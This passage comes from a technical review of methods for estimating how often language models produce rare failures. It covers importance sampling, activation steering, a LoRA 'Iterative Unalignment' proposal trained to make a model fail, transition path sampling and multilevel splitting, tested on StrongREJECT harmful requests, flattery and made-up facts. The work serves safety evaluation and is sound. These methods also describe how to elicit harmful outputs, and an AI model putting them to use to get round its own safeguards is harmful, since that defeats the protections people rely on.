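On that measure, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, QLD beat GLD, and GLD was barely better than the constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are further from linear and respond more to combinations of tokens, which would fit the weakness of ITGIS, since it tilts each token independently. MHIS also did better on hexadecimal strings and the template of initials, while ITGIS did much better on random Spanish words.

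The four methods ranked the same under squared logarithmic error. But the choice of loss matters when comparing QLD with a later method, a form of splitting that works on internal activations. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this method beats QLD on the one- and four-layer models under losses that treat over- and underestimates about equally.

The setting is narrow in ways that help importance sampling. Real prompts do not consist of independent tokens, but ITGIS is defined only for inputs that do, and MHIS relies on them to draw replacement tokens with little computation. QLD and GLD would work unchanged on any inputs that an evaluator can sample. The event is also artificial, since a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. However, the two importance samplers are fairly basic. The Alignment Research Center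 (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, says in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that more advanced samplers might have done better. The team did not try them because its research focused more on extrapolating from activations.

### Making each step cheaper

Every step of the random walk takes a forward and a backward pass, even when the walk then rejects the edit. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, January 2026) presents a version that first screens edits with a quick gradient-based test and runs the model only on those that pass. The general technique is called *delayed acceptance*. *Efficiency of delayed-acceptance random walk Metropolis algorithms* (Sherlock, Thiery and Golightly, 2021) describes how a second accept-or-reject stage corrects for the quick test's errors, so a crude screen can slow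 the walk down without changing its long-run distribution.

On a sample of 350 measured probabilities, the screened walk took 16.4% less time than MHIS on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. This saving allows roughly a fifth more steps for the same computation, which is a small improvement when the probabilities span four orders of magnitude. The screened walk also saved time on the two- and four-layer models.

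The same experiment also included GPT-2, which is larger than any model in the original study, and both versions of the walk missed its true values by a wide margin. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low because, with 2¹⁶ model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the walk hardly ever reaches an input that produces the chosen token, which makes the effective sample size tiny. If they are right, running the walk for a fifth more steps would help little.

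## Importance sampling over a language model's outputs

When the prompt is fixed and the response is random, the proposal can itself be a language model. Its token probabilities add up to 1 at every step, so it has no unknown normalizing constant, unlike the tilted distribution in Wu and Hilton's random walk over inputs. Write f for the target model and g for the proposal, both with the same prompt. The importance weight of a response x₁, …, x_T is a product of one ratio per token:

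w(x) = f(x₁)/g(x₁) × f(x₂ | x₁)/g(x₂ | x₁) × … × f(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})/g(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The weights take little extra computation because a transformer needs one pass per token to write a text but only one pass to score a finished one. In Yang and colleagues' timings on GPT-2 Small, each weighted sample took about 10% longer than a direct sample. The hard part is finding a proposal that fails often and in the same ways as the target model.

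### Steering, mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by *steering*. While the model writes, they shift its internal activations along a fixed direction that makes failures more common. When the strength of the shift is zero, the proposal is the target model itself. A stronger shift reduces event scarcity by producing more failures, but it tends to increase weight dispersion because the responses become less like the target model's own.

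Two more settings move the proposal closer to the target model. *Mixing* draws each token from the steered model with probability 1 − α and from the target model with probability α. This resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture but protects much less against large weights. Hesterberg mixed whole samples, so no weight could exceed 1/α. Mixing token by token limits each token's ratio to 1/α, but a response's weight is the product of these ratios. With α = 0.5, the weight of a 20-token response can reach 2²⁰, about a million.

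*Switching* samples the first few tokens from the steered model and the rest from the target model. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before it. With α = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 32.

Suppose the target model begins its response with a certain word once in a thousand times, and 30% of the responses that begin this way are failures. If it never fails otherwise, its failure probability p is 0.0003, and direct sampling needs about 333,000 responses for a relative error of 10%. A proposal that picks this first word 20% of the time and then uses the target model for the rest of the response fails on 6% of its responses. Every failure has the same weight, 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so there is no weight dispersion, and about 1,600 responses give the same relative error.

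Suppose the target model also fails after an ordinary first word, and that these failures add another 0.0003 to the failure probability. Steering the first token does not make them more common, and a sample of 1,600 contains none of them about two times in three. When that happens, the estimate is close to 0.0003, half the true value, and the observed failures all have equal weights.

Angell and colleagues use their cross-entropy tuning to choose the steering strength, α and the switching point for each target model, then use the same settings for every request to that model. This avoids tuning for each request, but the shared settings can't suit all requests equally well.

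### What 10,000 direct samples can check

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the five safety-trained models described earlier. For each request, the researchers drew 1,000 responses from the proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the failure rate in 10,000 direct samples. Most weighted estimates were close to the direct ones, and the average error of weighted estimates shrank faster than that of direct sampling as the number of samples grew. The researchers also tried other steering strengths with 500 samples per request, and the settings they had selected gave the lowest squared error for all five models.

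The 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples that Angell and colleagues report matches the ratio of 10,000 direct samples to 1,000 or 500 weighted ones. A gain as defined earlier requires equal accuracy relative to the true probability, so this ratio does not quite qualify. At p = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, so the direct estimate used as the reference has a relative error of 100%. Even a method that returned the exact probability would often disagree with it by a factor of two. The reference is better at 10⁻³, but ten failures in 10,000 responses still give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The true gain could be well above 20, and this test would not show it.

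The comparison also excludes every request for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no failure, which leaves only 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion distorts the results near the lower limit. A request with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 samples. If it does, the reference is at least 10⁻⁴, so a correct weighted estimate looks at least ten times too low. Otherwise the request is excluded, and even a large overestimate by the weighted method goes unnoticed.

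The researchers also raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value. At p = 10⁻⁴, a thousand direct samples usually contain no failure. The resulting estimate of zero is raised to 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 100, and a lower floor would have made the measured error larger.

Some of the weighted estimates are far too small for the references to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², which means direct sampling would need about 200 billion responses to produce a single failure. Observing no failures in 10,000 responses is compatible with any probability up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate may be right, but a proposal that produces only unlikely kinds of failure also gives tiny estimates, as the mean-10 proposal did in the five-standard-deviation example.

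Angell and colleagues also tested the method on harmless prompts. They estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behavior. The reference was again 10,000 direct samples per question. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

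The method requires access to the model's weights. Finding the steering direction requires examples of the behavior or of prompts that invite it, and choosing the settings requires some failures among the tuning samples. Yang and colleagues point out that if the event is rare enough, collecting those failures is itself a rare-event problem.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target model to fail, a method they call *Iterative Unalignment*. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices can alter every next-token distribution in ways that depend on the preceding text.

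Training needs a signal before any failures have occurred, but the judge's verdict is 0 for almost every response, so it doesn't show which change would help. Training therefore uses a *surrogate* S(x), a quantity that is differentiable with respect to the weights and tends to rise as failures become more likely. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the response, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token over all positions. This average changes smoothly even if the token never appears.

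The surrogate can be imprecise because the judge defines the event. If the surrogate also favors harmless responses, the proposal wastes samples on them, but the judge scores them zero and the estimate remains correct. A surrogate that misses some kinds of failure is a much worse problem. Training may then make those failures rarer in the proposal than in the target model, and each one sampled gets a very large weight.

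A penalty limits how far the proposal moves:

R(x) = Σ_t Σ_v g(v | x_{<t}) ln[ g(v | x_{<t}) / f(v | x_{<t}) ],

where x_{<t} is the text before position t and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The inner sum is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two models agree about the next token and grows as the proposal concentrates on tokens that the target model considers unlikely. Penalizing the weight dispersion χ² might seem more direct. But the largest contributions to χ² come from failures that the proposal hardly ever produces, so a batch of its samples usually misses them. The divergence depends mostly on what the proposal produces often, which makes it much easier to measure.

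Each training step draws 128 responses from the current proposal and updates the proposal's parameters to increase the average of S(x) − λR(x). The method also adjusts λ to move the ratio of effective sample size to number of samples toward a target. While fewer than 10% of the responses are failures, it computes this ratio from all the importance weights and aims for 0.5%. With 128 responses the ratio can't fall below 1/128, or about 0.8%, so λ can only decrease in this phase. Once failures are more common, the method uses only the failures' importance weights and aims for 10%, raising λ when the ratio is too low.

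After 300 steps, training stops and the evaluator estimates p from new samples. If the ratio were at its 10% target over all possible failures, χ² would be 9. With failures in 30% of the samples, the evaluator would then need about 3,200 samples for a relative error of 10%, according to the earlier variance formula. But the ratio covers only failures that the proposal has produced, and Yang and colleagues stress that it can stay high while whole groups of failures are missing.

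### Events with known probabilities

To check the method at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could measure another way. Most of the 319 events have the form "this token appears in the first L tokens of the response". The target models are GPT-2 Small, with responses of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the larger Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters and responses of 10 tokens. Each model responds to one fixed prompt that invites a story.

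The reference calculation uses ordinary responses from the target model. At every position, it records the probability that the next token is v, and it adds these probabilities up until v appears or the response ends:

p̂(v) = average of Σ_t f(v | x_{<t}) × [1 if v has not yet appeared, otherwise 0].

The event happens exactly when v first appears at one of the positions. The formula replaces the outcome of each random draw with the probability of drawing v, which leaves the average unchanged and removes most of the variance. If v has probability 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, a single response gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ even if v never appears in it. The same responses can be used to estimate the probability for every token in the vocabulary.

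With 1,024,000 responses, this method gave an estimated probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ for the rarest 50-token event, with a relative error of 0.74%. Direct sampling would need about 4.6 trillion responses for the same accuracy. These reference values are much more precise than those of Angell and colleagues, and more precise than Wu and Hilton's values for their rarest tokens.

### Quantile log error

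Mean squared relative error is a poor guide to methods whose weights vary widely. An estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of (10 − 1)² = 81, and one a hundred times too high has 9,801, but one that is too low has at most 1, even if it is zero. A method that nearly always underestimates can therefore appear very accurate as long as none of its samples has a huge weight. Yang and colleagues saw this with one token of probability near 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates for that token were mostly too low and were the worst in the comparison, yet it showed the largest improvement over direct sampling in squared relative error.

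They therefore use the *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true probability. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time has an infinite quantile log error.

For direct sampling, a quantile log error of 1 amounts to a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes about 3/p samples, the same number as in the rule for runs without failures. This standard is lenient; a relative error of 10% would take 100/p samples.

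### Gains with and without training

At this standard, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples on average, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, it reduced computing time by a factor of about 950. The factor was about 1,750 for 10-token responses and 1,660 for 30-token responses. Stricter accuracy requirements lowered these factors, but they stayed above 800 down to a quantile log error of 0.5, which is an error of about a factor of three. Some of the results for the strictest requirements are extrapolated. When the stored samples did not give an accurate enough estimate, the researchers resampled them and then added simulated direct samples until the estimate met the requirement.

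A small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 128 responses after training, the average quantile log error for GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ was 1.2, so 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. This is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁶, but not to tell whether a new version of a model fails half as often as the old one.

Training takes a fixed amount of computation, so it pays off only for rare events. For 10-token responses from GPT-2 Small, training one proposal took 213 seconds, enough time for about 46,000 direct samples. Since direct sampling needs 3/p samples, it is faster for any event more common than about 6 × 10⁻⁵, however good the trained proposal is. Results for events that require three particular tokens show the same pattern:

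| Three tokens required | Probability | Direct samples | Samples after training | Gain without training cost | Gain with training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| In a set order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| In a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| In any order | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 58 | 0.6 |
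| In any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |

Events whose tokens can appear in any order need more samples because the proposal has to keep every possible order reasonably likely. Larger models also seem to need more samples. For single tokens with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ of appearing in a 10-token response, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 samples after training and GPT-2 Small needed about 350. Yang and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is five times as large.

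They did not run the method of Angell and colleagues, because it needs example failures. But they trained a simple shift of the activations, similar in form to steering, with the surrogate and penalty of Iterative Unalignment. On 50-token responses, this shift lost more of its advantage than the LoRA version as the required accuracy rose.

Another drawback is that the researchers trained a separate proposal for every event, each with one fixed prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that methods based on a learned proposal may also fail if the evaluator later redefines the event. The old samples still have correct weights, but they may include few failures under the new definition, or the weights of those failures may be very uneven.

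### What the token events leave untested

These events can be verified with a reference formula, which makes them unlike most real failures. For the rarest 50-token event, applying the formula to 128 ordinary responses would give a relative error of about 66%, without a proposal distribution or any training. The researchers withheld this shortcut from the methods under test, which were given only whether the token appeared. No comparable shortcut exists for a failure that a judge can recognize only after reading the whole response.

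The surrogate is also unusually good, because raising the log-probability of a token at every position is almost the same as making the token appear. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate based on a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, but they did not test one on an agent. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a proposal to produce one token and used it for events that required additional tokens or allowed alternative ones. The error grew as the event differed more from what the surrogate rewarded.

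One set of events used a profanity classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each token. The reference probabilities for these events came from direct sampling, which limited how rare the events could be. The rarest had a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 18%. For the strictest threshold on GPT-2 Small, a trained proposal needed 64 samples, while direct sampling needed about 35,000. But drawing those direct samples takes about 160 seconds, less than the time needed to train a proposal for a single token.

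### Tilting by rewriting the end of a text

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* avoids building a second model. It applies exponential tilting to whole responses, with a score s(x), a tilt θ and an unknown normalizing constant Z(θ). As with the tilted inputs earlier, this takes a random walk. The walk is a version of *transition path sampling*, which chemists developed for simulating rare changes in molecules. Each step picks a random position in the current response, keeps the text before it, and lets the target model write a new ending. The walk moves to the new response x′ with probability

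min(1, e^{θ[s(x′) − s(x)]}),

and otherwise stays at x. For responses of fixed length, nothing else enters the formula, because the new ending comes from the target model itself and its probabilities cancel. With θ = 0.1, the walk always accepts an ending that raises the score and has a 61% chance of accepting one that lowers it by 5.

An evaluator can therefore use the method without seeing the target model's weights or token probabilities, as long as the model's interface lets them supply the start of a response and request the rest.

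One value of θ is rarely enough. A weak tilt doesn't reach the tail, and a strong one says little about how the tail compares in size with the rest of the distribution. *Umbrella sampling* runs the walk at several values θ₁, …, θ_K and treats the pooled responses as samples from a mixture. If a share αⱼ of them comes from run j, the weight of a response is

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ αⱼ e^{θⱼ s(x)} / Z(θⱼ).

The constants Z(θⱼ) are unknown, but each must equal the average of w(x) e^{θⱼ s(x)} over the pooled samples. This gives one equation per unknown, and a computer can solve them together. Direct samples, for which θ = 0 and Z = 1, fix the overall scale. The method works only if runs with neighboring values of θ produce some of the same scores, because this overlap links the probability of the tail to that of the ordinary range.

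The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The prompt was the opening of a story, and each response was 100 tokens long. The researchers used two scores: the log-probability of the response and a readability index that estimates the reading age a text requires. A high reading age counts as a failure because the model is meant to write for children. For each score, they combined runs at ten positive and ten negative tilts with 200,000 direct samples, generating about 400 million tokens in total. They compared the results with those from 4.2 million direct samples, which took about the same number of tokens.

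The combined runs gave estimates for scores that never occurred in the direct samples, with probability densities orders of magnitude lower. The confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower. But the only outside reference was the direct sampling, which contained no samples from the far tails. The researchers also made an internal check by comparing estimates from half the steps with those from all of them. In the tails, some of the differences were nearly as large as the estimates, which they take to mean that the values are probably right to an order of magnitude.

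The method needs a score with many possible values. If the only score is a judge's yes or no, all non-failures get the same score, so the walk cannot approach a failure gradually. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* suggests guiding the walk with a smoother score that tends to be higher when the event occurs, such as a count of suspicious words, and using the judge to decide whether the event occurred.

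### The random walk on rare tokens

Yang and colleagues ran this procedure on five of their token events, using GPT-2 Small and 10-token responses. For the score, they used their own surrogate, the average log-probability of the token. The walk and its direct samples produced 128,000 responses per event, which the researchers counted as taking 1.38 times as much computation as training a proposal and drawing 128 samples from it.

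| Reference probability | Estimate from the random walk | Estimate from Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

When the token's probability was below about 10⁻⁵, the walk never produced it. At 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the walk produced it only about six times as often as direct sampling would, while the trained proposal produced it in 17% of responses.

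Part of the reason may be that the tilts were weak for this score. They ranged from 0.1 to 1 and were the same for every event. If a response makes the token a hundred times likelier at one of its ten positions, its average log-probability rises by only 0.46, and even the strongest tilt makes the response just 1.6 times as common. Stronger tilts might have found more, but in the TinyStories experiments, strongly tilted walks often got stuck on a single extreme text because almost any new ending lowered the score and was rejected.

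Rewriting only the end of a text also makes the opening slow to change. In a 100-token response, at most about 5% of steps can alter any of the first five tokens. A step that does so discards nearly everything that gave the text its high score, so the walk usually rejects it. This method therefore finds it especially hard to reach failures that depend on an unusual opening, which are the failures that steering the first few tokens is best at producing.

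## Splitting over inputs and internal activations

Splitting starts with ordinary samples from the reference distribution, keeps those closest to failure, and generates new samples that are at least as close. Repeating this several times replaces one tiny probability with a product of moderate ones. The method needs no proposal distribution or importance weights. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces splitting to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published it in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier. When a simulated particle got deep into the barrier, the program split it into several copies and counted each as a fraction of a particle.

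The method attracted little interest until the 1990s. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published *subset simulation* in 2001, for buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes, and Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published *adaptive multilevel splitting* in 2007. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats these as two names for one method. Both set their levels during the run, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the distribution of scores in advance.

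### A product of conditional probabilities

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the principle with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but given the heads so far, the next toss always has a probability of one half. For a score s(x), levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, and a rare event defined as s(x) ≥ L_K, the same reasoning gives

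p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

This is exact, because a sample above one level is also above every lower level. The first factor needs only direct sampling. Each later factor needs samples from the reference distribution restricted to scores above the previous level, and the algorithm builds these from the survivors of the round before:

1. Draw N samples, called *particles*, from the reference distribution and score them.
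2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the particles, often 10%, lies above it. If this would go past the threshold for failure, use the threshold.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles at or above the level.
4. Discard the other particles and copy the survivors until there are N again.
5. Move every particle with a Markov chain (a random walk like the one in MHIS), so that the copies spread out.
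6. Go back to step 2, unless the level has reached the threshold.

The chain accepts or rejects small changes as MHIS does, but it uses the reference distribution instead of the tilted one. It also rejects any change that takes the score below the current level.

An engineering model can have a thousand random inputs, and a proposal that changes all of them at once will almost certainly be much less probable than the starting point. Au and Beck therefore accept or reject the change to each input separately, then run the model once on the combined result to check its score. The chain can then move even when it rejects many individual changes.

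In the five-standard-deviation example, levels that each keep 10% of the particles would be near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. About 28.7% of the particles above 4.75 are also above 5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.287, or 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

### The ideal case and its two assumptions

Suppose that p = 10⁻⁹ and that all N particles in every round are independent. Each factor is then a direct-sampling estimate of a probability of 0.1, with relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N. The relative variances of independent factors add up when they are small, so the product of nine factors has relative variance 81/N. A relative error of 10% requires 81/N = 0.01, so N = 8,100 and the nine rounds take about 73,000 evaluations in total. Direct sampling needs 10¹¹ evaluations for the same relative error, about 1.4 million times as many.

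The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of levels, because more levels require both more rounds and more particles per round. An event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ would take four times as many evaluations as one with probability 10⁻⁹. For the five-standard-deviation event, the same calculation gives about 40,000 evaluations. The best simple tilt needed only 570, but the evaluator had to know where the event was to use it.

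Keeping more than 10% of the particles at each level lowers the variance for a given N. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) gives the best possible relative variance as ln(1/p)/N, which is about 20.7/N at p = 10⁻⁹. An algorithm that replaces only the lowest-scoring particle at each step approaches this limit. It would need about 2,100 particles and 43,000 replacements for 10% relative error, so the saving in evaluations is modest.

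These figures assume that the score is graded. If a judge only answers yes or no, there are no intermediate levels to set. The same problem can occur in a network with a hidden trigger if its score stays flat until the trigger appears. The figures also assume that raising the score leads toward the failures that matter, because the algorithm discards any particle with a low score, even one that is one change away from failing.

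The calculation also assumes that the chain *mixes* within each level, meaning that it runs long enough for its position to no longer depend on where it started. Copies that haven't moved far add little new information, so the real variance is higher than 81/N. Running the chain longer helps, but every step that reaches the score check requires another evaluation. With 1,000 steps per particle in each round, the 73,000 evaluations become about 65 million, and the gain drops from 1.4 million to about 1,500. Bousquet makes the same objection to splitting in general, that the variance is excellent but the chains can greatly increase the number of model runs.

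Some chains hardly mix at all. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) describe failures that lie in several separate regions, where the chains can get trapped in one region and produce a wrong estimate. Suppose half of all failures are of a second kind, but only one in 300 inputs above the first level leads toward them. A run that keeps 100 survivors will include none of those inputs about seven times in ten. If that happens and the chains can't cross between the regions, the run will estimate about half the true probability, and nothing in its output will indicate a problem.

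The estimator is unbiased when the levels are fixed in advance, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Versions that choose levels during the run can also be unbiased, but the proof assumes perfect sampling within each level and scores that never tie. Scores for language models often do tie, because many prompts can produce answers of the same length.

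### Random perturbations of images

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They took an image that a classifier labels correctly, changed every pixel by a random amount of at most ε, and estimated how often this changed the predicted label. The score is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it rises smoothly toward zero as an image approaches misclassification.

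Earlier methods for verifying networks checked whether any harmful perturbation existed. If none exists, ordinary adaptive splitting never stops, because it keeps finding slightly higher levels below the threshold. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

The first test of the method used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting used 10,000 particles, kept 10% of them at each level, and ran 1,000 Markov chain steps per level. It classified all 500 properties correctly, while ten billion direct samples missed the eight rarest violations. Where direct sampling gave a usable reference, the splitting estimate agreed closely with it.

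Each direct run took about three minutes and a typical splitting run about three seconds, but that ratio is a poor measure of the gain because the direct runs used ten billion samples, far more than the less rare events require. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, splitting with these settings uses 50 to 60 million evaluations. Direct sampling would need about 185 million to match splitting's ideal-case accuracy, so splitting reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of only three or four. The researchers found that 100 chain steps did nearly as well as 1,000 on this small network, which would raise the gain roughly tenfold.

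Keeping 25% or 50% of the particles biased the estimates for the rarer events and made the length of the chain matter a great deal, although keeping a larger share should have reduced the variance. A likely reason for the bias is that a larger share means more rounds of copying, and imperfectly refreshed copies become more alike with every round.

Networks with more inputs needed longer chains. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, 250 steps gave acceptably accurate estimates and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs with about four times as many input values per image, needed more steps for comparable results. The largest network was a classifier with about two million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate on this network and agreed with direct estimates from five million samples, which took about an hour.

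Direct sampling could check these results only when failures were fairly common. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through training meant to make it resistant to perturbations of up to 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), and reported failure probabilities as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Resistance to perturbations of 0.2 improved, but resistance to perturbations of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds. The trend is informative, but no experiment could confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹. They also warn that failure probability may be the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the perturbation, because the attacker needs only one failure, however improbable.

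### Splitting inside a language model

Text can't change gradually as an image can, so Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, change the model's internal activations instead of its input. Their method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), works on the 512 numbers that enter the model's final normalization and logit calculation. They use Wu and Hilton's task, models and reference probabilities, and their score is the chosen token's logit minus the largest other logit.

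Running the Markov chain requires knowing how probable each activation vector is. There is no known formula for this, because the reference distribution is defined over input strings. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a *prior*, an approximate distribution over activations. They run the model on 65,536 random inputs, change coordinates so that the components are uncorrelated with variance 1, and model each component as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a normal one but has much heavier tails. About 0.2% of its values exceed 5, compared with 0.00003% for a standard normal variable.

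For a particle u and prior π, each step of the chain proposes

u′ = u + h ∇ ln π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. The gradient comes from the prior, not from the network, so it pulls the particle back toward typical activations. The levels supply the movement toward the rare event, because the chain rejects every proposal below the current one. Each run used 2,000 particles and 900 chain steps per level.

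The method therefore estimates the probability of the rare event under the prior. If the prior is wrong, more particles and longer chains will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In a test on 12 tokens with the hexadecimal strings, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal prior. With independent Student-t components, six estimates were that low at ten degrees of freedom, one at five, and none at three. Replacing the independent components with a joint Student-t distribution, in which extreme values tend to occur together, also removed the last of these underestimates.

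The chains seemed to work well. Scores became nearly uncorrelated after tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available. Repeated runs also agreed closely. For a given token, the base-10 logarithm of the estimate typically had a standard deviation of at most 0.10 across runs. But the errors varied much more from token to token, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.1 on the same scale, or factors of roughly 5 to 1,000. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence that an estimate is right. There may also be no actual input that produces a given activation vector in the tail of the prior.

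### Why the ranking depends on the loss

To avoid Wu and Hilton's fitted correction for estimates of zero, Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates with the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The integral adds up a cost for every probability t between the truth and the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) makes small values of t more expensive, so underestimates cost more as α rises. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and the factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same at any rarity. Like Wu and Hilton's Itakura–Saito loss, it is a proper scoring rule. An optional further factor gives rarer events more weight. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats over- and underestimates by the same factor equally:

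| Estimate divided by truth | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 59.3 | 992 |
| 1/10 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 59.3 | 5.9 |

This explains the split result against quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the method that recombines parts of sampled activations. QLD's estimates are systematically too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Those from GA-AMLS are centered closer to the truth but more scattered, and a few are far too low. With α = 2, an estimate a thousand times too low costs as much as 168 estimates that are a thousand times too high. The average losses over the eight reference distributions reverse accordingly:

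| Layers in the model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

A few bad cases dominate some of these averages. On the two-layer model, the hexadecimal strings alone account for about two-thirds of the GA-AMLS loss at α = 1.5 and over 90% of it at α = 2. GA-AMLS's advantage also depends on how rare the token is. For tokens with reference probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models even at α = 1.5.

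An auditor worried about missing a dangerous behavior may prefer QLD's overestimates, but one choosing which of many behaviors to investigate would do better with estimates centered on the true probability.

Both activation methods did much better than the importance samplers, whose average losses at α = 1.5 ranged from 225 to 707. The importance samplers had performed best in Wu and Hilton's study, but two changes favored QLD here. The new comparison omits the fitted correction that had compensated for estimates of zero, and Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the QLD code. The size of the importance samplers' losses is also partly arbitrary, because ε determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. At the value of ε used for α = 1.5, that penalty is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵.

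GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and 72 seconds for ITGIS, which runs the model 65,536 times. A GA-AMLS estimate uses as many arithmetic operations as about 7.6 million runs of the model. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, that many direct samples would contain about eight failures and give a relative error of 36%, which is better than GA-AMLS typically achieved. But a GA-AMLS estimate takes only as long as about 370,000 runs, so the comparison depends heavily on the hardware and code. Splitting has a clear advantage only for events with probabilities well below 10⁻⁶.

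### Turning random numbers into prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to whole answers from models accessible only through an interface. Its method, RareTrap, needs no logits or activations from the target model. RareTrap generates each prompt from a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers, so the Markov chain can move in a continuous space.

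A second model, the *surrogate*, supplies the map from numbers to text. Language models represent each token as a vector, its *embedding*. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, RareTrap computes

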